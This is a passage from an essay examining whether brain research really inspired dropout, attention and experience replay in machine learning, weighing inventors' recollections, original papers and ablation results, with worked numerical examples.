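The claim may be partly true, even though the citation does not support it. In MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, a transcript of a discussion apparently held in the autumn of 2023, Hinton said that dropout came from thinking about how "neurons occasionally don't spike when they should". Hinton worked for Google, DeepMind's parent company, when Hassabis and colleagues wrote their review, so they may have heard something similar from him. His recollection, about eleven years after the event, is weaker evidence than a document from the time, but he is one of dropout's inventors.

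Hinton was connecting dropout with the brain in 2012. In July, the month the paper appeared, he gave a talk called *A computational principle that explains sex, the brain, and sparse coding*, a title that presents the brain as something the principle explains. The abstract in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* also uses machine learning to explain the brain. Neurons could send a precise number through the exact time of a spike, but those in the cortex appear to send randomly timed spikes instead, which seems clumsy. According to the abstract, recent results in machine learning show that random spikes work better for the kind of processing the brain has to do. The success of dropout is also given there as strong support for the theory of sex.

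Hinton's slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, from his years at Google, give a fuller version of the argument about spikes. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, or 100,000 synapses per second of experience. A learner with so many adjustable connections and so little data risks overfitting, and noise in its activity reduces that risk. Random spikes may therefore be better than exact values. In the 2017 interview with Clark, Hinton offered this only as one possible reason why neurons spike.

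An argument of this kind uses the success of dropout as evidence about neurons, so it would be circular to then use the same account of neurons as evidence that dropout works. Yet the story that spread is that the brain inspired dropout. *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, a blog post from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists dropout among the techniques inspired by the randomness of neural activity.

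A widely repeated anecdote, usually traced to a Reddit question-and-answer session with Hinton, has nothing to do with biology. Hinton noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing and guessed that the bank moved them around to make it harder for them to conspire in a fraud. Dropping random units would break up conspiracies in a network in the same way. Dropout also had a precedent within machine learning. Baldi and Sadowski, who analysed dropout mathematically, point out that researchers had been injecting randomness into neural networks since the 1980s. Before 2012 some were already training denoising autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct clean data from corrupted inputs. Extending the noise from the inputs to the hidden units was a fairly small change that someone could have made without thinking about neurons or genes.

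These accounts are compatible, since Hinton could have thought about tellers, genes and neurons in the same year. They also share the idea that a group is more robust when its members cannot depend on particular partners. That principle is so general that anyone who knows dropout works can find more examples of it, such as a sports team that rotates its players. Several such stories therefore add little to the likelihood ratio. If networks had instead worked best with very precise signals, people could have found a brain analogy for that too, because Hinton told Clark that some neurons definitely do use exact timing, for example to judge which ear a sound reaches first.

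### Explanations that do not need biology

The 2012 paper also contains a statistical explanation. Averaging the predictions of many different networks usually reduces error, but training them separately takes a lot of computation. A network with N hidden units has 2ᴺ possible masks, and each mask defines a smaller network that shares its weights with the others. Hinton and colleagues therefore describe dropout as an extreme form of bagging, which trains several models on different random selections of the data and averages their predictions. For a network with one hidden layer that outputs probabilities for a set of categories, halving the weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2ᴺ networks, rescaled to add up to one. In deeper networks, it gives an approximation that works well in practice.

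The averaging explanation comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the output is a plain sum, as in the four-unit example, the squared error of the finished network is never larger than the average squared error of the masked networks it combines. But this doesn't show that the finished network will beat one trained without dropout, which is what an engineer needs to know.

Another explanation treats dropout as a penalty on large weights. Write cᵢ for the full contribution of unit i, which is its weight times its activity, and y for the right answer. With a fair coin for each unit, the squared error averaged over all masks is

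(y − ½Σcᵢ)² + ¼Σcᵢ²

The first term is the squared error of the finished network. The second measures how much the output varies as dropout removes and restores units, and it grows with the square of each contribution. With contributions of 2, 2, −3 and 2, the second term is 21/4, the 5.25 from the example. Minimising the whole expression means fitting the data while keeping each contribution small. Because a contribution depends on activity as well as weight, the penalty is strongest on the weights of highly active units. Stefan Wager, Sida Wang and Percy Liang worked out a more general version of this result in 2013.

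Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that dropout is an approximate form of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single set, and each random mask acts roughly like one sample from that distribution. An engineer can leave the masks on after training, run the same input many times and use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. Hinton and colleagues had contrasted dropout, which treats all the masked networks as equally important, with Bayesian averaging, which gives more influence to models that fit the data better.

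The penalty explanation shows most clearly when dropout should help. When a network has many weights and few examples, a penalty that limits overfitting is worth having even if it distorts the fit a little. With more distinct examples, there is less overfitting to prevent, but a fixed dropout rate still distorts the fit. The Bayesian explanation also suggests that dropout should help less as data accumulate, because a Bayesian learner's initial assumptions then matter less.

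Hinton and colleagues saw a difference of this kind between the layers of their own networks. Dropout was "far less advantageous" in convolutional layers, which have less capacity to overfit because they share weights. Someone who knew only that neurons fire irregularly would have had no reason to expect this, since neurons in the visual cortex fire irregularly too. Hinton's argument about synapses and seconds of life gives a reason by comparing the number of adjustable connections with the amount of data, and that comparison works just as well for a network without spikes.

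### Dropout in language models

Developers of language models have gradually used less dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to up to 0.3 in the original transformer of 2017, and then 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. LLaMA's developers did not report using any in 2023. Large language models are typically trained on most of their pretraining text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

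Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout is harmful in that situation or only unnecessary. They pretrained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, on ten billion tokens of web text, where a token is a word or part of a word. They also pretrained Pythia models, which learn to predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. Some models had no dropout, and others had dropout at a rate of 0.1 (BERT) or 0.3 (Pythia). A third group had "early dropout", which was used only for the first 35% of training. Zhuang Liu and others had proposed this schedule in 2023 after finding that dropout at the start of training could help networks that fit their data too poorly. The usual explanation, that dropout reduces overfitting, does not cover this effect.

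The models without dropout did better on every measure of capability. They predicted unseen text more accurately. The Pythia models were better at picking out the grammatical sentence in pairs that tested 67 grammatical phenomena, and the BERT models were better at answering questions about a passage. The advantage was only marginal for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than none. Liu and colleagues compared rates of 0, 0.15 and 0.3 on the larger Pythia model, with three runs each, and found that higher rates slowed learning and reduced performance more.

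They also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, for example by making a model give a different object for a known relation. Edits made with a method called MEND succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, but edits made with another method, ReFT, showed no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so changing one leaves the others in place. If they are right, dropout still produced the redundancy its inventors wanted, but that redundancy no longer improved performance.

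Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold in similar settings, although their largest model is small by current standards and a model with more weights can overfit more easily on the same amount of data. The result also fits the explanation based on overfitting, because these BERT models had dozens of tokens for every weight, whereas a person has, by Hinton's estimate, 100,000 synapses for every second of life.

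Liu and colleagues turned dropout on for all their BERT models when fine-tuning them on the two reading tasks, at rates of 0.1 and 0.15, because the training went through the examples two or three times. They did not test whether it helped. If developers run short of new text and pretrain on the same text many times, dropout may become useful again, and they would have to find the right rate by experiment.

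### The four questions

Neuroscientists knew about irregular firing long before dropout appeared in 2012, but it is less certain that this knowledge led Hinton to the method. His later recollection supports that account, while the inventors' papers point to a theory of the role of sex in evolution.

There is little sign that the finding settled a design choice. Hinton and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 because the extreme rates they tried tended to do worse. Copying synapses that transmit one signal in ten would have suggested dropping 90%. They also turned dropout off after training, while real neurons keep firing irregularly when an animal uses what it has learned.

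Dropout also uses a different type of noise from neural firing, so an engineer who set out to copy the statistics of firing would have built a different method. Compare one unit with an activity of 4 and four units with an activity of 1 each, all with weights of 1. If the activities are average spike counts in a Poisson process, the variance of the total is 4 in both cases. With dropout at 0.5, the variance is 4 for the single unit but only 1 for the four units, so dropout discourages a network from concentrating its activity in a few units. Hinton pointed out this contrast in his slides, where he called Poisson noise special because it is neutral about how many units the activity is spread across.

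The closely matched digit and news experiments indicate that randomly omitting units caused the gain. None of the 2012 experiments compared dropout with noise that was more like the firing of neurons, so they give no evidence that a likeness to the brain contributed.

According to the best evidence, dropout makes language models worse when they see their pretraining text only once. It is still reasonable to try when a network has many weights and has to learn from the same limited data several times.

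## Attention and where its name came from

In machine learning, attention is a weighted average whose weights a network recalculates each time it computes the average. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) brought it into machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, and it is now the central operation in language models. Two of the inventors later recalled getting the idea mainly from how people translate. The name suggests an origin in the study of the mind, however, and Hassabis and colleagues listed attention among neuroscience's contributions to AI.

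### One vector for a whole sentence

The neural translation programs of 2014 had two parts. An encoder read the source sentence one word at a time, and a decoder then wrote the translation one word at a time. Both were recurrent networks, which carry a vector (a list of numbers) from each step to the next and update it with every word. The encoder's final vector was the decoder's only information about the source sentence. In the version that Bahdanau and colleagues used for comparison, this vector held 1,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Cho and others had already found that such programs got rapidly worse as sentences grew longer, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck.

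Their own program keeps a separate vector hⱼ for every source word j. Before the decoder writes word i of the translation, a small network gives each source word a score eᵢⱼ, based on hⱼ and the decoder's current state. The program turns the scores into weights, an operation called softmax, and uses them to average the vectors:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The decoder receives a new average, cᵢ, for each word it produces.

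Suppose the program is translating "the black cat" into French. It has written "le", and the next word should be "chat".

| Source word | Score | Exponential of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| black | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the vectors were single numbers, say 10 for "cat", 20 for "black" and 30 for "the", their weighted average would be about 14.2, closest to the number for "cat". For the next word, "noir", the scores change and "black" should get the largest weight. The program can therefore handle languages with different word orders.

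Nobody has to label which words correspond. A slight change in a score slightly changes the average, so backpropagation can train the scoring network together with everything else. If the program picked only the word with the highest score, a slight change in a score would usually not change the choice, and backpropagation would have no gradient to use.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested the method on English-to-French translation, using BLEU, which gives higher scores to translations that overlap more with human ones. They trained programs with and without attention on the same sentences of up to 50 words, for about four and a half days each. The program with attention scored 26.75 and the other 17.82, although the one with attention had made fewer than half as many training updates. A program with attention that had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still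 higher than the score of the program without attention that had trained on longer ones.

The control was not perfectly matched, because the program with attention also had more weights and an encoder that read each sentence in both directions. But the gain was larger for long sentences, and the better of the two attention programs did no worse even on sentences of 50 words or more. The bottleneck theory had predicted this pattern, and extra weights alone would not obviously produce it.

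*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which made attention the core operation and removed the recurrent networks. The transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The full operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. When the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, the operation is called self-attention, and it gives each token a new vector that mixes in information from the others. The original transformer did this eight times in parallel in each layer, with different learned weights,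 and had six such layers in its encoder and six in its decoder.

### What the inventors remember

About ten years after the 2014 paper, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked Bahdanau how it came about. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism* reports his answer and one from Bengio.

Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's laboratory when he started to work on the bottleneck. He first planned to use two "cursors" that moved through the source sentence and the translation, an idea he took from a network by Alex Graves. This was too complicated to finish during the internship, so he tried cursors that moved in step, which worked but was inelegant. He then realized that the decoder could learn to search for where to put the cursor. He said this was "sort of inspired by" English exercises at his middle school, in which a pupil's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts. He named the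 program RNNSearch, and he credits Bengio with adding the name "attention" in one of the last passes over the paper.

Bengio recalled that the group knew of earlier networks that attended to different parts of an image, such as the one in Larochelle and Hinton's *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine* (2010). He also mentioned much older work in cognitive science and neuroscience. But he said his own insight strengthened when he thought about translation. People concentrate on one or a few words at a time, whereas the existing programs worked like someone who reads a whole French book and then writes the English version from memory. He wanted the program to divide a fixed budget of attention among all the words, because backpropagation could train that.

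Both men connect the idea with the way people translate, and both describe a practical problem they had to solve. Bengio presents the earlier research as something the group knew about, while Bahdanau told Karpathy that the idea arose in the laboratory without influence from earlier cognitive science papers. These statements are compatible, but neither supports the article's conclusion that work in cognitive science and neuroscience inspired the mechanism.

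Recollections can reveal steps that a paper leaves out. The 2014 paper doesn't mention school exercises or cursors, and it cites no research on psychology, visual attention or the brain. But it fits Bahdanau's account of the engineering, because it discusses a handwriting program by Graves as a similar approach and explains that the position in that program could only move forwards.

Memory is also fallible, and people who know that an idea succeeded may remember its origin as neater than it was. Bahdanau recalled that Bengio had put the word "attention" in the paper's conclusion, but Turing Post checked and found it only in a passage on the fourth page, where it appears three times. Bahdanau may have been thinking of a draft, and the detail hardly matters, but errors in remembering private thoughts are much harder to catch. The two accounts are also not fully independent, because the men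 worked together and Turing Post approached Bengio after Bahdanau's story was public.

Even if Bahdanau remembers those exercises perfectly, he cannot know what he would have invented without them. He believes that someone would have found attention anyway once graphics processors were fast enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber had introduced a related method, fast weight programmers, in 1991, and later researchers showed that it was equivalent to a simplified form of self-attention. There is also a selection effect, because journalists rarely ask people about the school memories behind methods that failed.

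### Watching people translate

Translators look back at the source text as they work. This is an observation about behaviour, and making it requires no knowledge of neurons. It was useful because it came with a reason, which is that translators cannot remember every detail of a long text and would do worse if they could read it only once. The translation programs of 2014 had the same memory limitation, so the link between looking back and translating well carried over to them, as Bartha's conditions for a good analogy require.

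The argument also works without the human example. A vector of fixed length cannot keep every detail of ever longer sentences, and Cho had already found that translations got worse with sentence length. In Norton's terms, this limit is the fact that covers both cases, and the pupil at a desk illustrates it. The human example probably helped the inventors think of a solution, but it added little to the probability that the solution would work.

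### Networks that copied the moving eye

Other researchers did start from biology. The human eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, the fovea, so it has to jump from place to place to take in a scene. Larochelle and Hinton built a network that received images through a similar sensor. The sensor copied the pixels around a chosen point and averaged the rest over hexagons that grew larger towards the edges. The network combined each glimpse with its position, and a controller estimated which position would be most useful to look at next.

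The argument for designing a program that moves its gaze around was explicitly based on the brain. If a visual system with billions of neurons uses this strategy, the argument went, it is likely to help a program with a few thousand units even more. This assumes that eyes work this way because the brain is short of processing units, and that a program would have no better way to cope with the shortage.

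With four glimpses of each handwritten digit, the best version of the glimpse network had an error rate of 2.76%, against 3.03% for a standard classifier that saw whole images. On photographs of faces with seven expressions, six glimpses gave 62.7% accuracy, against 58.2% for a standard classifier. But a control that applied the same kind of feature detector at all 49 positions reached 61.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the glimpse network's result. The glimpses therefore mostly saved computation. Each test also used only one of the two features that Larochelle and Hinton had copied. The digit test fixed the four positions in advance, and the face test used a sensor with no blurred surroundings.

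Research on human eye movements inspired Mnih, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind to build a program that viewed an image in a series of glimpses (*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, 2014). Each glimpse consisted of several square patches around one point. Each patch was twice as wide as the one before, but the program shrank them all to the same number of pixels, so the wider ones were blurrier. For an image of 60 by 60 pixels, three patches reduced 3,600 numbers to 432. A recurrent network combined the information from successive glimpses and chose the next point. Because that choice was a random draw, backpropagation could not train it directly, so the program used reinforcement learning, which made a sequence of glimpses more probable if it had led to the right answer.

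Mnih and colleagues placed digits at random positions among fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, their glimpse network had an error rate of 5.23%, compared with 7.83% for a small convolutional network with roughly as many weights. On images of 100 by 100 pixels, the error rates were 10.83% and 16.51%, and the glimpse network needed no more computation than before. This is good evidence that a glimpse network could beat a convolutional one on cluttered images at that scale. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the retina-like blur and how much from choosing where to look.

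Larochelle and Hinton had predicted that biologically inspired vision systems would need glimpses to work well on large images. Mainstream computer vision took a different approach. *Saccader* (2019) reports that its glimpse-style network classified ImageNet photographs accurately after a few glimpses, but that pretraining the component that picks the locations helped. Researchers have since become interested in glimpses again as a way to save energy. The system in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) learned only to recognise objects, yet it often looked where people look, for example at faces and hands.

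Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, list about two dozen systems of this kind since 2014 and note that they still consist of the components Mnih and colleagues laid out. Many have dropped the retina-like blur and use plain rectangular crops. Hassler and colleagues built their own system largely to study human gaze, and they describe standard vision models as passive, taking in the whole image in a single pass. In their experiments, networks that learned where to look during training beat networks trained on random locations. So choosing where to look helps a system restricted to glimpses, but these experiments don't show that the restriction itself is worthwhile.

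In a 2017 experiment, Cheung and others let a network learn how to arrange a limited number of sampling points. When the network could move its gaze but not zoom, it learned an arrangement with a sharp centre and a coarse periphery. This suggests that the fovea is a good solution for an eye that cannot zoom, but a computer can zoom and often already has the whole image in memory.

### Attention in brains and in transformers

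Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". In a typical experiment, a person or monkey looks at the centre of a screen, and a cue indicates where something will appear. Subjects perform better at the cued place, even though their eyes have not moved. Neurons that respond to that place typically fire 20 to 30% more, and their firing varies less from trial to trial. Neuroscientists call this top-down attention, because signals from higher brain areas change how the brain processes what the eyes take in. In bottom-up attention, something conspicuous, such as a flash, draws attention by itself.

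The 2014 attention mechanism partly resembles top-down attention, because the decoder's state, which reflects what it has to write next, determines the weights on the source words. Lindsay argues that self-attention is less like biological attention because it has no recurrence, which the brain relies on to process sequences, and no obvious top-down signal from a task. She sees it as a way of producing a good encoding of each word in context, and suggests that its closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school".

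An essay in The Transmitter makes a similar objection, that transformers assign a strength to the relationship between every pair of words, whereas cognitive neuroscientists use "attention" to mean selective processing guided by expectations or by the will. An animal that attends to one place does less work processing the others. Self-attention limits only the weights, which must add up to one. It still compares all pairs of positions, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. An input of 1,000 tokens requires a million comparisons each time the operation runs, and one of 2,000 tokens requires four million.

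Some researchers defend the comparison. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that bottom-up attention could be a variant of self-attention with a narrower range of strengths, but identifies a key difference between machine attention and top-down attention. Lindsay finds the closest parallels in vision. Glimpse networks resemble eye movements, and networks that give different weights to different parts of an image resemble attention without eye movements, since both scale up the activity for one location while the input stays the same.

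Parallels between attention in transformers and attention in the brain are easy to find, partly because the word "attention" covers so much. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* distinguishes attention to places, to features and to objects, and Lindsay adds general alertness and the control of memory. She also cites an article by psychologists and neuroscientists titled "No one knows what attention is". One writer matches self-attention to priming and another to bottom-up attention. With so many processes to choose from, finding one that resembles self-attention is weak evidence about why transformers work.

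### The four questions

Research on attention in people and animals is much older than the 2014 paper. But the inventors' own account suggests that the method was inspired by the behaviour of translators, and later reports of similar operations in brains don't change where it came from. Biological inspiration is better documented for glimpse networks, whose inventors cited the human retina and eye movements at the time.

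The example of human translators may be why the decoder can return to any source word. Unlike a reader, whose eyes rest on one place at a time, the program spreads its weights over the whole sentence so that it can be trained by backpropagation. Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring self-attention in the transformer: the amount of computation per layer, how much of it can run in parallel, and the number of steps a signal must take between distant words. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, which wastes hardware that can do many calculations at once. The researchers cited no neuroscience, and they compared different numbers of parallel attention operations by experiment. A single operation scored 0.9 BLEU points below the best setting, and 32 also did worse than eight.

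The 2014 comparison is good evidence that attention itself improved translation. The transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two BLEU points with a fraction of the training compute, but it differed from them in many ways. None of these experiments tested whether making a method more like the brain improves it.

Attention still works in today's largest language models, in the form that Lindsay considers less like biological attention. Glimpse networks, which copied the eye much more closely, remain a specialised line of research and are probably most promising for tasks where processing a whole image in full detail takes too much computation.

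## Experience replay and the hippocampus

In experience replay, a learning program stores its past experiences and later trains on them again. DeepMind used it in a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Among methods that people trace to the brain, it has one of the strongest analogies. Rats also reactivate recent experiences while they rest, neuroscientists have a detailed theory of how this helps them, and the Atari program did far worse without replay. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had published the method more than twenty years earlier, for reasons that didn't draw on research on rats.

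### Hippocampal cells during rest and sleep

The hippocampus is a structure deep inside the brain. People who lose it on both sides can no longer form new memories of facts. In rats it contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. As a rat runs down a corridor, place cells fire one after another, and researchers can look for the same sequence later.

Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in Deep Learning*, trace the first evidence of replay to experiments published in 1989 and 1994. The firing rates of a rat's place cells during sleep correlated strongly with their rates during the task the rat had just done. Later experiments found that the cells also fired in a similar order, and replay can run much faster than the original experience.

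Replay can differ from what the animal experienced. In one maze experiment, the replayed paths included shortcuts that the rats had never taken. Some sequences run backwards after a reward, and this effect is stronger when the reward is larger. Replay also happens while animals are awake, and replay of a recent experience fades within hours. The visual cortex replays in coordination with the hippocampus, which Hayes and colleagues regard as direct evidence that memories move from one to the other. Such a transfer would produce coordinated activity, but the coordination could also arise if both areas responded to a common signal.

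### A fast store that teaches a slow learner

Damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly and later reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where the synapses change a little each time. In their account, old memories survive the damage because they depend on these accumulated changes.

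They drew on artificial networks to explain why a brain would need two systems. A network that learns one task and then another often forgets the first because both tasks use the same weights. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a single unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might need to output 2 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 0). If it has learned the first answer with both weights at 1 and then trains only on the second input, w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 1, so its output for the first input drops from 2 to 1. If training alternates between the two inputs, the weights approach 0 and 2, which give the right answer to both.

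McClelland and colleagues concluded that a network can learn the structure in its experiences if it takes in each item gradually and mixes it with others. An animal that has just found food or met a predator can't wait for gradual learning, so it also needs a fast store. Replay lets the slow learner learn from new memories in the fast store, mixed with others. Not all memory researchers accept this theory. In an update of it, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) note that it drew on earlier ideas by David Marr. Hassabis and colleagues later used Marr's levels of description to decide what to borrow from the brain.

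This theory is a much better basis for an analogy than the observation that neurons are noisy. It identifies a problem, explains how replay solves it, and applies to any learner that stores everything in shared weights. An analogy based on it therefore largely meets Bartha's two conditions for a good analogy. But much of the support for the theory comes from experiments on artificial networks, so an engineer who borrows it from neuroscience is partly relying on a finding about those networks.

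### Q-learning and the replay buffer

The Atari program uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

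The expression in brackets is the prediction error from temporal-difference learning, with Q in place of V. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next situation, and the step size α determines how far the estimate moves.

Suppose an agent walks through a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 for stepping out of C. All the value estimates start at 0, the learning rate α is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the first walk, only the estimate for C changes, to 1. On the second walk, B rises to 0.9, and on the third, A rises to 0.81. An agent that stores the first walk and replays it backwards learns all three values from that one walk, because it updates each room's estimate before using it to update the previous room's.

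Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table of estimates, so DeepMind's agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, uses a convolutional network to calculate them. The network receives the last four frames and outputs a value for each of up to 18 joystick and button positions. Training with a replay buffer works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action and observes the reward and the next screen.
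2. It stores the situation, action, reward and next situation as one record. The buffer holds a million records, about 18 hours of play, and new records replace the oldest.
3. After every four steps, the program draws 32 records at random from the whole buffer.
4. For each record, it calculates the value that Q(s, a) should move towards, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). It uses an older copy of the network, the target network, so that this value does not shift with every update.
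5. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to bring the estimates closer to these values.

The random draws matter because consecutive frames are alike. If n examples each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. With 32 examples and a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.9σ², so the 32 examples carry little more information than one. With 32 independent examples, it is about 0.03σ². Learning from consecutive frames can also make the agent forget what it has learned. If the agent starts to prefer moving left, it sees mostly the left side of the screen, and training on those frames can spoil its estimates for the right. Random draws from the buffer mix experiences from many hours of play.

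The buffer also reduces how much new data the agent needs. The agent draws 32 records for every four new ones, so it uses each experience about eight times on average.

### Atari scores with and without replay

DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper on the agent included an ablation in which the researchers switched replay and the target network on and off separately in five games. Parr (2025) gives the scores in round numbers in a set of lecture slides, *DQN and Atari Games*.

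| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

In five games, adding replay to an agent that already had a target network multiplied its score by between 2.6 (River Raid) and about 32 (Breakout). Replay alone also beat the target network alone in every game except Seaquest. The sample is small, but adding replay produced a large gain in all five games. Few brain-inspired methods have such clear evidence that the brain-inspired part caused the gain.

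The experiment tested storing experiences and drawing them at random. It did not separate the benefit of mixing experiences from the benefit of using each one several times, and it did not vary how closely the replay resembled that of the hippocampus. The hippocampus replays sequences of places in order or in reverse, while the Atari agent draws single steps at random. This difference matters because shuffling removes the correlation between examples. Copying the order in which rats' cells fire would have brought some of the correlation back.

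### Lin's reasons and DeepMind's

Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, presented experience replay as one of three ways to speed up slow learning algorithms. Lin (1992) gave a fuller account in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, explaining that ordinary reinforcement learning uses each experience once and throws it away. He called this "wasteful" because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly. He did not use any finding about the brain to justify the method, and his reference list contains no research on the hippocampus.

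Lin tested replay in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, where an agent had to collect 15 pieces of food and avoid four enemies. It received a reward of 0.4 for each piece of food and −1 for dying. The agents played in 300 randomly generated environments, and Lin repeated the experiment seven times. Agents with replay learned significantly faster, but those without it had mostly caught up after 300 plays.

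Lin's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), added a second reason for replay. An agent that spends a long time in one part of its world may forget what it learned about another part, and replay refreshes that knowledge. Two years later, McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain uses much the same remedy. Both proposals respond to a kind of forgetting that researchers had already found in neural networks, so their agreement is less independent than it appears.

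Psychology may still have had an indirect influence. Lin compared replay to Dyna, a system by Richard Sutton that learned a model of its world and practised on imagined experiences. According to Hassabis and colleagues, theories about the role of mental models in human learning inspired Dyna. But those theories are about imagination and don't cover cells that fire again during sleep.

When DeepMind first described the Atari agent, in 2013, its researchers cited Lin's dissertation and justified replay on the grounds that successive frames are correlated and the mix of data changes. One of them, Martin Riedmiller, had trained Q-learning networks on stored experiences as early as 2005. The biological account came with the *Nature* paper. *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post by Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) published at the same time, called replay "neurobiologically inspired" and linked it to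 the reactivation of recent experiences in the hippocampus. Both men had studied the hippocampus, and both co-wrote the *Nature* paper but not the 2013 one. Kumaran later said in R&D World that complementary learning systems theory had inspired components of the network.

In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues made a stronger claim, writing that replay "was directly inspired by" theories of how the brain's memory systems interact and comparing the buffer to "a very primitive hippocampus". Their discussion of replay does not mention Lin, who published the method four years before the 1995 theory, so their statement is wrong as a history of the invention. It may still be true of DeepMind's decision to use replay. Researchers there who knew the theory could easily have found Lin's technique more promising because of it, and they could have discussed this without mentioning it in the 2013 paper. But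 that paper cites Lin and gives a statistical argument for replay, which suggests that the team had enough reason to use it without the hippocampus.

Lin's own version resembled rat replay more closely in one respect. He chose stored episodes at random but replayed each one from end to beginning, because rewards then spread back through the episode faster, as in the corridor. Neuroscientists first reported backward replay in rats in 2006. This is a good example of convergence, because Lin had worked out why backward order is useful before anyone knew that brains use it, so he could not have shaped his argument to fit the finding. The match gives some support to the idea that replay helps rats learn from rewards. It adds less to the case for backward replay in a program, because an engineer can check Lin's argument directly.

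### Closer copies of the hippocampus

If likeness to the brain explains the success of replay, agents should improve as their replay becomes more like that of an animal.

The best-known refinement is prioritised replay. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a buffer that favours records with large temporal-difference errors. The program draws record i with probability pᵢ^α/Σₖpₖ^α, where pᵢ is the size of the error on that record and α now controls how strong the preference is. At α = 0 every record is equally likely. The program also makes smaller updates for records it draws often, to limit the bias from uneven sampling. The method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. One version raised DQN's score in Alien from 570 to 1,191 but lowered it in Amidar from 133 to 99. The agent Rainbow combined several improvements to DQN, and the simplified version in *Revisiting Fundamentals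 of Experience Replay* (2020) keeps four additions, including prioritised replay, because earlier tests had found them the most important.

Prioritised replay favours surprising events, although Hassabis and colleagues describe it as favouring highly rewarding ones, as the hippocampus seems to do. A large reward that the agent predicts perfectly has an error of zero and gets a low priority, while an unexpected loss gets a high priority. Surprise and reward often occur together, and there is evidence for both preferences in animals, so either rule could have been compared to the brain. The rule based on errors has a direct engineering justification, since the network has nothing left to learn from records with no error.

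A later DeepMind agent, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), did favour rewarding experiences. It drew equally from rewarding and unrewarding experiences when it trained its network to predict rewards. Rewards are rare in many games, and without this adjustment the network would have trained on few examples of them. The agent did not use the same preference when it replayed experiences to improve its estimates of future reward.

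Evidence on backward replay in deep networks is thinner. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) found more stable results in Breakout with a buffer of 100,000 records, a tenth of the usual size. But the comparison agent also used a different variant of Q-learning, so the order of replay may not explain the difference.

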